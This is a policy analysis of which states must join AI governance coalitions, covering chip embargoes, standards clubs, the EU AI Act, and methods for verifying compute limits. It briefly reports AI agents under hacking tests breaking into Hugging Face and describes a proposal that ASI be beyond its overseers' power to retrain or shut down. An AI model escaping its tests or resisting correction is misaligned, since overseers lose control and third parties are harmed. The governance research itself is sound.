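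A coalition's share of world GDP and population does not show whether it can restrict the chip supply. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea together have only about a tenth of world GDP and 3 percent of world population, so they could not start the agreement alone. The United States and India could, with 30 percent of GDP and 22 percent of population. Taiwan would add nothing to either total if the members used World Bank data, because the bank publishes no separate figures for it.

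If the Netherlands stayed out of the chip group, the others would still have 21 percent of GDP and 23 percent of population. The agreement would take effect on schedule, but without the government that licenses ASML's exports.

The drafters could add a third condition based on chips, much as the Montreal Protocol used consumption of the chemicals it controlled. They might require that members' firms together supply, say, half the world's high-bandwidth memory. A similar condition for EUV machines would amount to naming the Netherlands, giving the Dutch government the same kind of veto that has held up the test-ban treaty. It might be easier to let the agreement start without the chip suppliers but delay its export controls until enough of them had joined.

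### Pressure on the first members

Critics of the proposal point out that the United States can press countries one at a time and make an early exit attractive. It already has the means, since the November 2026 rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia and Brazil, both members of the market group. Before the agreement took effect, the United States might need to persuade only one large economy to stay out. Without Britain, for example, either group would fall below 20 percent of world GDP, and the remaining states would have to find a replacement.

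Under general treaty law, an agreement already in force does not lapse merely because departures reduce its membership below the number it needed to take effect. The remaining members would still be bound but would have less power to make outsiders comply, so each departure would give the next state more reason to leave.

The costs to the first members could also be severe. They would have 22 percent of world GDP and would be restricting trade with two countries that together have 43 percent. The entry-into-force condition keeps a state from having to act alone, but the group it acts with could still be too weak.

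Replying to a critic, one of the proposers accepted that bilateral pressure was a difficulty and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also argued that governments would resist American pressure if they were deeply convinced that ASI could cause human extinction or leave the United States permanently in control of everyone else. Leaders with weaker motives might be easy to tempt away.

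Penalties would help only if members feared them more than what Washington could do, and a coalition with a fifth of the world economy may not be able to impose penalties that severe. The second reply is more persuasive, but it makes membership depend on a government's conviction. A treaty has no way to measure conviction, but it could require difficult early steps, such as adopting an export ban before the agreement takes effect.

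The critic argued that American or Chinese leaders who expected ASI within two to five years would accept enormous losses to get it first. The proposer called the argument reasonable and cited it in support of including the right of self-defence. In the worst cases, he said, economic measures might slow the superpowers' programmes long enough for middle powers to organise a military deterrent. The plan would then depend on states that can threaten force against the United States or China, which may not be the states with large populations or chip factories.

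### Trading support for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published nearly opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop ASI and thinks middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to the best AI. The middle powers it has in mind are mainly liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

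Under this plan, middle powers would host secure data centres for American developers, invest in the companies and use so much of their AI that cutting off supply would be expensive. They would insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea that Forethought concedes is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

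That threat depends on the same suppliers as the chip group's embargo, and the United States could resist it with the same tools. The Dutch government cannot credibly offer ASML's machines to China if Washington can block the sale by withholding parts. The Dutch could still hurt American chip production by refusing to deliver machines.

Forethought also wants a safeguard in case the United States becomes powerful enough to ignore its promises. Middle powers would demand that ASI be designed to refuse any order to crush them. To make this binding, the US government would have to give up the ability to retrain the system or switch it off. Forethought admits that this could look insane to the US government and would be very hard to verify.

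The two plans differ most on what middle powers should fear. If ASI is likely to escape human control, guaranteed access to it protects nobody, and helping American developers go faster increases the danger. If people can control it, a country that joined the embargo could lose years of economic growth and have no say in how the technology is used. Forethought's plan partly allows for loss of control, because it would have middle powers demand a slowdown if they saw the United States heading for total dominance. They would have to do so while they could still cut off the chip supply, since Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the American lead grows.

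## Who must join for shared safety standards to bind developers?

Countries that make no chips and train no leading models can still add to the pressure a standards club puts on developers, because developers have customers there. In principle, no single state has to join, as long as the members' combined market is large enough. But the stricter the club's safety rules, the harder it is to do without the United States.

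### When compliance pays

Suppose a developer earns revenue R worldwide, and a share s of it comes from the club. Let m be its margin, the part of each dollar of sales that remains after the cost of serving the customer. Leaving the club's market would cost the developer s × m × R a year. If following the rules costs C a year, the developer complies when

C < s × m × R.

This margin excludes training costs, because the developer pays them whether or not it sells in the club. A company that loses money overall can therefore still lose a lot by giving up a market. Besides paperwork, C includes any losses from releasing a model later than competitors because of longer testing, or from weaker sales because the model refuses more requests.

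Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion and a margin of 50 percent. Applying the rules to everything it sells would cost $2 billion a year. It could instead build a separate version for the club, which would cost $500 million a year to maintain, plus the club's share of the $2 billion.

| Club's share of sales | Yearly profit at stake | If the developer can sell only one version | If it can sell a separate version in the club |
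|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.5 billion | Leaves the club's market | Complies only in the club, for $0.8 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | Complies everywhere | Complies only in the club, for $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | Complies everywhere | Complies only in the club, for $1.5 billion |

The separate version lets the developer stay in the smallest club's market. With the two larger clubs, it lets the developer ignore the rules outside the club. The developer will apply the rules worldwide only when F, the cost of maintaining the second version, is greater than (1 − s) × C. With these figures, the club would need to account for more than 75 percent of the developer's sales.

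A developer may follow the coalition's rules only in member states, and how much that matters depends on the danger. Rules that require labels on deepfakes benefit people in member states even if the developer drops the labels elsewhere. But rules meant to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons give members little protection if the developer follows them only inside the coalition, because someone outside could use the less safe version and release the weapon anywhere.

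Rules on how a developer trains and secures its models are harder to confine to one market, because the versions it sells inside and outside the coalition usually come from the same training run. The developer could still sell coalition members an older model that meets the rules and offer its newest one only elsewhere.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A club can also penalise an outsider's whole economy. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. He simulated 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. For each combination of price and tariff, he looked for a stable club, meaning that no group of countries could gain by joining or leaving together.

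| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | About 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable club |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable club |

A modest tariff was enough to sustain a club when the carbon price was low, but at $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every country to join. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff costs an outsider the same amount regardless of that price. A small club also buys little from outsiders, so its tariff hardly hurts them. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target because few countries joined.

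An AI club could have the same problem. Many states might join a club that required a few weeks of testing, and most developers might comply. If the club instead required every developer to wait a year before releasing a model, it might attract so few states that it achieved less than it would have with the weaker rule.

In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a climate club that has a carbon price of $25 and already includes every other rich country. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club charged outsiders no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the tariff were 4 percent. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs the United States could then charge the remaining outsiders. Even without those tariffs, joining would leave it $7.4 billion better off, because staying out would expose American exports to the club's tariffs.

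No single member is necessary in the model, but some regions joined much more often than others. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, the European Union joined in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent. Countries that trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply had the most reason to join.

A general tariff has a clear advantage over a ban on unsafe AI products because it also puts pressure on states whose developers export little. A Chinese developer that sells mainly in China would lose little if the club refused its products, but China would lose a great deal if the club taxed all its exports. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of goods for a similar reason. Coal-fired power stations produce a large part of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such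 a tariff would hardly affect those emissions.

The comparison also leaves out some of an AI club's difficulties. In the model, small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, whereas a ban on a leading AI system would hurt the club's own users. The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. And it doesn't include what people who fear an AI disaster worry about most, a catastrophic threshold beyond which the damage becomes unlimited.

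### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club specifically for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that had written them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse goods made using AI from an uncertified state at any stage of production. They could also restrict exports of chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

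Under one version of the standards, each state would license developers, large training runs and data centres. The thresholds might be 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 1,000 chips for a data centre. National regulators would inspect the companies, so the United States would not have to show an international body how its leading models work. Small states could ask that body to inspect companies for them.

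Aviation already works partly this way. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban their airlines from the United States if they don't. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. Governments therefore have a reason to regulate their airlines properly even if nobody at home demands it.

Trager and colleagues argue that AI certification would become extremely desirable to any state with a commercial AI industry if most large markets demanded it. A large market with no developers counts because its customers increase the club's share of a developer's sales. In the invented example, a club with 30 percent of the developer's sales puts $3 billion of profit at stake. If a member that has never trained a model but accounts for 12 points of that share leaves, only $1.8 billion remains, less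 than the $2 billion cost of complying. A developer that can sell only one version would then leave the club's market.

A member might also be tempted to keep buying from uncertified states while other members give up that trade. The proposal's stronger version would deny certification to any state that did not apply the trade restrictions. Members would then enforce the rules unless they agreed to change them. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow, leaving only a weaker agreement or none.

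They also consider starting with a smaller club of aligned states. Its members could agree faster and would trust one another with more technical information, but other states would be less likely to see the club's standards as legitimate or to follow them.

American membership matters more if the club certifies states rather than individual developers. If the United States refused certification, all its developers would lose access to the club, however careful they were. Members would also have to give up most of the world's leading models, and perhaps a lot of software built with them. Rules that apply directly to companies, like the EU's, let a developer qualify whatever its government's position.

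### What Europe has managed alone

In *The Brussels Effect*, which gave the EU's influence over foreign companies its usual name, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can spread its rules abroad without other governments' cooperation. For this to work, she argued, a government needs a large market, capable regulators and a willingness to set strict rules. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to keep separate versions of their products.

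One large market can be enough to bind companies when compliance costs them much less than leaving. Data protection is the clearest case. Trager and colleagues cite Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft as companies that adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to the European market, and they credit the law with affecting company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. This is weaker evidence that one market could enforce a rule that would make a developer hold back its best model.

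The EU's AI Act tests the idea on AI developers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

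The signatures are encouraging but weak evidence that the rules changed anyone's behaviour. The Act's duties also apply to Meta, which did not sign, so the signatories only accepted a convenient way to meet obligations they already had. Some may have been following most of the code before they signed.

Companies sometimes delay or withhold products in Europe while continuing to sell others there. In 2024 Apple delayed some AI features there, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could process images. Apple brought most of the delayed features to European iPhones the next year, and Meta still offered text-only models. These disputes were about competition and data protection, so they don't show how developers would respond to costly safety rules.

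Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For the invented developer, 3 percent would be $600 million, less than a third of the yearly cost of complying. A company that expected only one such fine might decide to pay it. Losing a market with 30 percent of its sales would cost it five times as much as the fine every year.

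The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. In late August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

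By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups urged the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

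Checking those declarations takes expertise. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A state with skilled evaluators could therefore strengthen the club even if it added few customers.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Soares describes this as part of the Trump administration's growing criticism of European digital rules. The Google case did not concern AI safety, but a ban on an American model would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

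### Could a club work without the United States?

The argument for going ahead without the United States is that a company has to follow the law wherever it sells. Five large American companies signed the EU code without their government joining a club. A club without the United States or China could in principle cover more than half of world GDP, although GDP is only a rough guide to where developers earn their money. If its members agreed on one set of rules, developers would also save the cost of meeting several.

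The club could make a believable threat without excluding every American model. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI complied and one competitor did not, European customers could easily switch from that competitor to the other three. The threat would be much weaker if all the leading developers refused together, because members would then have to do without the best AI or accept it on the developers' terms.

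The American government could make such a refusal more likely. Let P be the yearly loss it can impose on a developer that complies with the club, for example by cancelling contracts. The developer now complies only if

C + P < s × m × R.

If the club accounts for 30 percent of the hypothetical developer's sales, the right-hand side is $3 billion and C is $2 billion, so a penalty of just over $1 billion would change the developer's decision. If the United States joined instead, it would remove P and raise s, and the developer would lose the largest market where it could safely sell an unregulated model.

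Washington could also pressure the club's members with tariffs or by limiting their access to American AI. The June 2026 directive that made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two models shows that Washington can cut off foreign users. A ban on retaliation, like the one in Nordhaus's proposed climate treaty, would not bind the United States unless it signed.

Checking what developers do at home is also a problem. Trager and colleagues propose leaving inspections of American companies to American regulators. A club without the United States would have to send its own inspectors, rely on the companies' documents, or test the finished models from outside. American law could prevent the companies from handing over sensitive information.

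A club that includes the EU and several other large markets can therefore probably get American developers to run tests, document their models and report incidents, because these duties cost little compared with the profit at stake. The club probably cannot make them delay their best models for many months if the American government objects. The EU seems to recognise the limits of acting alone. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects that to take time.

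The club can shut out Chinese products without losing most of the leading models, but it has little leverage over Chinese developers that sell mainly at home. To bind those developers, either the Chinese government would have to adopt the rules itself or the club would have to impose a wider penalty, such as Nordhaus's tariff.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization rules limit how a club may treat outsiders. Trager and colleagues think restrictions on unsafe AI would generally be lawful. Governments may take measures needed to protect life or health, as long as these are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and may also act to protect their essential security interests. Trager and colleagues admit that how far trade law covers AI is debatable, and they claim only that these exceptions arguably extend to how a product was made.

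The club's restrictions would be easier to defend if they relied on an international standard and applied equally to its own developers. Refusing every product from an uncertified state would be harder to defend if some of that state's companies already met the standard, and a uniform tariff on all of an outsider's goods would be harder still. Nordhaus accepted that his tariff conflicts with current law and proposed amending national and international law instead of stretching the existing exceptions. He also warned that such a club could damage the open trading system, so the benefits would have to justify the risk.

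### What market pressure misses

A developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no direct sales from it for the club to threaten. The club can still punish a company that has other business there. Meta, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, and the EU's maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide turnover, not its revenue from AI models. The club has little leverage over a developer with no other business there. It also can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users in member states can download it from abroad.

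Developers also use their models internally before releasing them. A club can require records of that use before it admits the finished product, which gives a developer that plans to sell the model a reason to be careful. But a company could keep its most capable model for its own research and sell only weaker ones.

A model can do harm before anyone buys it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to METR, a research group that investigated the attack, the agents were being tested on their hacking abilities. A rule about how developers secure their tests might have prevented the attack, if the club could check that developers followed it, but barring unsafe products from sale would not have.

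Governments' own systems are even harder to bind. An army doesn't need access to foreign customers, and the states that write the rules usually exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in many of the countries it studied, and left military rules out of its count because governments often don't publish them. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI. They expected serious risks to appear first in civilian systems, since private companies were doing most of the leading work, and thought military agreements would take longer. If a government took over the development of its country's most advanced models, the club could no longer bind that work, however many customers its members had.

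## Who must take part for compliance to be verified?

Verifying an AI agreement, which means checking that its parties keep it, requires a different set of states from those the agreement binds. Malaysia could sign a halt to frontier training and then refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so it would be bound but nobody could check its compliance. China can be checked even if it signs nothing, because American satellites can photograph its data centres. Taiwan trains no frontier models, but verification needs its participation because its factories' records show how many AI chips exist.

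Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

- Developers used their declared computing power in the way they said.
- That use followed the rules.
- Declared data centres did no undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

This makes verification a weakest-link task, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Suppose the first three checks each work 90 percent of the time, but inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The system then has roughly a 20 percent chance of catching a state that cheats carefully, however much access the state gives to its declared sites.

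*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early review of ten methods, separates those that can be used on any state from those that need the state's permission.

### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling towers or chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container.

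The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 on this study alone, so intelligence agencies may do better. But the study did not test deliberate hiding, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example underground.

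Satellites can observe a state without its consent, but it still helps if the state signs the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide facilities from them. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites in their 1972 treaty on missile defences. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need the state's permission to fly over it.

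Electricity use is only partly visible from outside. Satellite images can show the transmission lines and substations that serve a very large data centre, but the records of how much power it draws belong to utilities, so the host state has to hand them over or let the utilities do so. Even with these records, a steady load of 10 megawatts proves little, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed it, by one estimate, and so do many cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure none conceals a data centre, which also requires the host state's consent.

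### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors could also follow each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until someone installs it in a declared data centre. The records they would need are spread over several states:

- Taiwan has TSMC's records of the processors it makes and packages.
- South Korea and the United States have the memory makers' records.
- The United States also has the sales records of Nvidia and of server makers such as Dell.
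- The Netherlands knows where ASML has delivered machines, which helps to rule out an unknown factory.
- China has the records of its own chipmakers.

Some of these records can substitute for others. Every AI chip needs memory, so South Korea's memory figures would reveal a large gap in Taiwan's chip count. But no one outside China has a full count of Huawei's chips. Foreign records of machines and memory sold to China would give at best a rough upper limit on its chip output, so this method needs China to take part.

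Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only three call for inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, a count of chips is only as accurate as the manufacturers' own reports. One of the three is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it also includes satellites, power monitoring, cameras, a register of chip locations and interviews.

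Inspectors have monitored factories before, under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, they could stand at the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them. Chips are harder to check this way because their appearance reveals little about what they can do.

Watching factories also does nothing about chips that have already left them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million with no known owner.

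The MIRI draft would close this gap with a register. Each member would list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster it has to declare, and update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed. The register is still only a proposal, and for now outsiders have estimates like Epoch AI's.

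### Inspectors and instruments in the data centre

Host states control access to the buildings that house the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of verification technology, rates physical inspection as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors with the chips full-time at first. They point out that the American nuclear regulator already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

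An inspector can see that the chips are there but not what they are computing. Several techniques could help with that:

- Power sensors could show that chips use more electricity than the declared work needs.
- Inspectors could rerun random parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and compare the results.
- Slow cables between chips could allow people to use finished models but make large training runs impractical, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections.

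A newer proposal is to put a recording device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would store a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the data that passes through, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for this.

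Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many verification technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Precise measurements might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. One per rack would be cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A coalition that starts soon would therefore depend heavily on how much access the host states allow.

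A coalition could reduce the number of host states it has to persuade. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative states. The United States could also make inspections a condition of further chip shipments to a host such as Malaysia.

Suspicious sites need a different procedure because nobody has declared them. Under the MIRI draft, a member could request a challenge inspection, and the state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each state would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating, but it still wouldn't know what was at the site.

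### Chips that report on themselves

Some checks could run inside the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. With both, a chip could sign a record of which code and data produced a model, without exposing the model.

Parts of this exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the British AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic. A limited form of the signed record is available as open-source software.

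The states that matter here are those where firms design and make the chips, mainly the United States, Taiwan and, for its own chips, China. These states must consent, and each side must also trust the other's firms. Chinese officials would worry that Nvidia or TSMC had built in a secret way to fake the records or shut the chips down, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Baker and colleagues think that publishing chip designs and scanning finished chips might reassure both sides, but consider the problem unsolved.

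The security record is also poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government are two to five years away, which is one reason their draft starts with inspectors.

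### People who know what happened

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for a version of Gemini. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, and the researchers' home state could supervise the interviews.

The developers' home states have to take part because they can punish whistleblowers. The draft would forbid these states to dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers or their families. Other members would offer asylum to whistleblowers who need to flee. Any safe country could do this, so the members that offer asylum are interchangeable.

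Baker and colleagues consider these methods among the quickest to introduce because they need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team under close surveillance. Developers may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work, leaving fewer potential witnesses. Builders, electricians and maintenance staff would still know that a data centre existed, though.

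Intelligence agencies can look for sources without the home state's permission. This gives the coalition some protection if that state blocks interviews, but only members with strong agencies can find sources this way well.

### Why each rival has to check the other

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would rely on the other's word. If China reported how many processors Huawei had made, the United States would want to inspect the factories. China would likewise want to inspect American data centres. Both countries must therefore take part, as hosts and as inspectors.

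The draft therefore gives each government its own verification programme. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. Both would also depend on the same instruments in many data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that the two governments agree on a simple public design, watch the instruments being made and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions.

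Other members could rely on this rivalry. A state with few satellites or spies might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, because each has a strong interest in doing so. This would let a coalition include many states that can verify little themselves. It works only while the two rivals watch each other. If they privately agreed to overlook each other's violations, the other members might never find out.

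### Could a neutral inspector do the work?

A neutral inspector would give those other members some protection. It might also ease both rivals' fear that foreign inspectors will steal models or trade secrets.

The usual model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. But it mainly checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material peacefully. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons, they inspected each other directly, and their 1991 arms reduction treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Precedent therefore favours having the two AI rivals inspect each other and having an international agency inspect countries such as Malaysia or France.

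The agency also depends on its members for information. Intelligence from national governments helped it uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment and prompted it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. A neutral inspector of AI would probably need the same help. Baker and colleagues note that letting an international agency do its own spying would expose states to new risks.

Two of the candidate inspectors do not exist yet. The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues could inspect companies on behalf of small states. The MIRI draft's Coalition Technical Body would do more of the checking but would be only partly neutral, because the United States and China would choose its head, provide its regular budget and see all its findings. A French company that declared its data centres to this body would in effect be declaring them to both superpowers. France might want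 a more independent inspector, but the superpowers would have little reason to give up direct access.

A neutral country could host the computers that inspectors use to rerun training and test declared models. Under a design by Baker and colleagues, the computers could also be on one rival's territory. The inspecting side would supply and run them, while the inspected side would control the surrounding building and check everything that left it. The main benefit of a neutral site would be to keep either rival from seizing the equipment in a crisis. Any country that both rivals accepted could provide the site, so the coalition doesn't need any particular neutral country.

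### What a 2 percent error could hide

If a state has 100,000 H100s on its register and 2 percent of the entries are wrong, as many as 2,000 chips could be somewhere else. Whether that matters depends on what the agreement is meant to detect.

The MIRI draft requires states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The missing chips could form 125 clusters of 16, each just small enough to stay undeclared, although the draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rule. A single cluster of all the missing chips would be 125 times the draft's limit for undeclared clusters.

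Other proposals set their limits much higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The times in the table assume the chips run at the same speed as in the MIRI calculations.

| Proposal | Banned above | Time 2,000 H100s would need |
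|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 months |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 years |

A register error that would hardly threaten the highest limit would let a state break the lowest within a week. If N is the number of chips on the register and c is the smallest number the coalition must not lose track of, the largest error it can accept is c / N. With 100,000 chips on this state's register, the coalition could accept an error of 10 percent and still be sure of catching a 10,000-chip cluster, but to be sure of catching a group of 16 chips it could accept only 0.016 percent.

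The problem is worse in larger states, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share. Based on figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, the United States hosts about 12 million H100-equivalents, so a 2 percent error would leave nearly 250,000 unaccounted for.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If 2 percent of the 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of n chips would include none of the missing ones with a probability of about 0.98ⁿ, so checking 150 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 16 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 chips to have the same chance. These checks would not detect smuggled chips that never appeared on the register.

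A missing chip might be a clerical mistake, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone. Finding missing chips would be harder than noticing that they are missing. Two thousand H100s draw about 2 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably detect. Under the MIRI timetable, authorities would locate clusters of more than 1,000 chips within ten days, mostly through supply records, interviews and inspections. All three methods work much better with the host government's help, but in the worst case that government is hiding the chips.

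### The states each method needs

| Method | States needed | Main weakness | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Any state with good satellites; no consent from the state observed | Unreliable below about 10,000 H100s, or if someone hides the site | In use |
| Electricity records | Host states, through their utilities | Other industries have similar loads | Utilities' ordinary records |
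| Chip counts | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Netherlands; China for its own output | Chips already sold or smuggled | Public estimates; the shared register is a proposal |
| On-site inspection | Host states | Takes many people and does not show what chips compute | Ready to use |
| Sensors and network recorders | Host states, and suppliers that both sides trust | Hard to make precise and secure at scale | Mostly designs |
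| Mechanisms in chips | United States and Taiwan; China for its own chips | Hackable, and rivals distrust each other's chips | Partial versions |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Developers' home states, and a state that offers asylum | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Established in other fields |

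## Who must take part in shared testing and incident reporting?

One skilled tester can find out what an AI model can do if the developer grants access. More states must take part if other governments are to accept the result, because everyone who relies on it must agree on how to test. When an AI system has broken into foreign computers, the state where the incident began and the states it reached must all take part in the warning.

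### Who can test a model before its release?

Developers choose who may test a closed model before its release, so the developer's home state is usually the most useful coalition member. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In June an executive order created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. But the order does not directly mention testing, and it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues think it is unclear whether the scheme will connect with the center's evaluations.

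Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, so American and British testers could assess China's Kimi K3 without Beijing's help.

A second tester can still be useful, because a low score may only mean that the first one asked badly. If several institutes test the same ability and get scores x₁ to xₙ, the model can do at least as well as

max(x₁, …, xₙ),

assuming nobody made a mistake in the scoring. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, so adding weaker testers does no harm but may add nothing.

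### Three institutes, three scores

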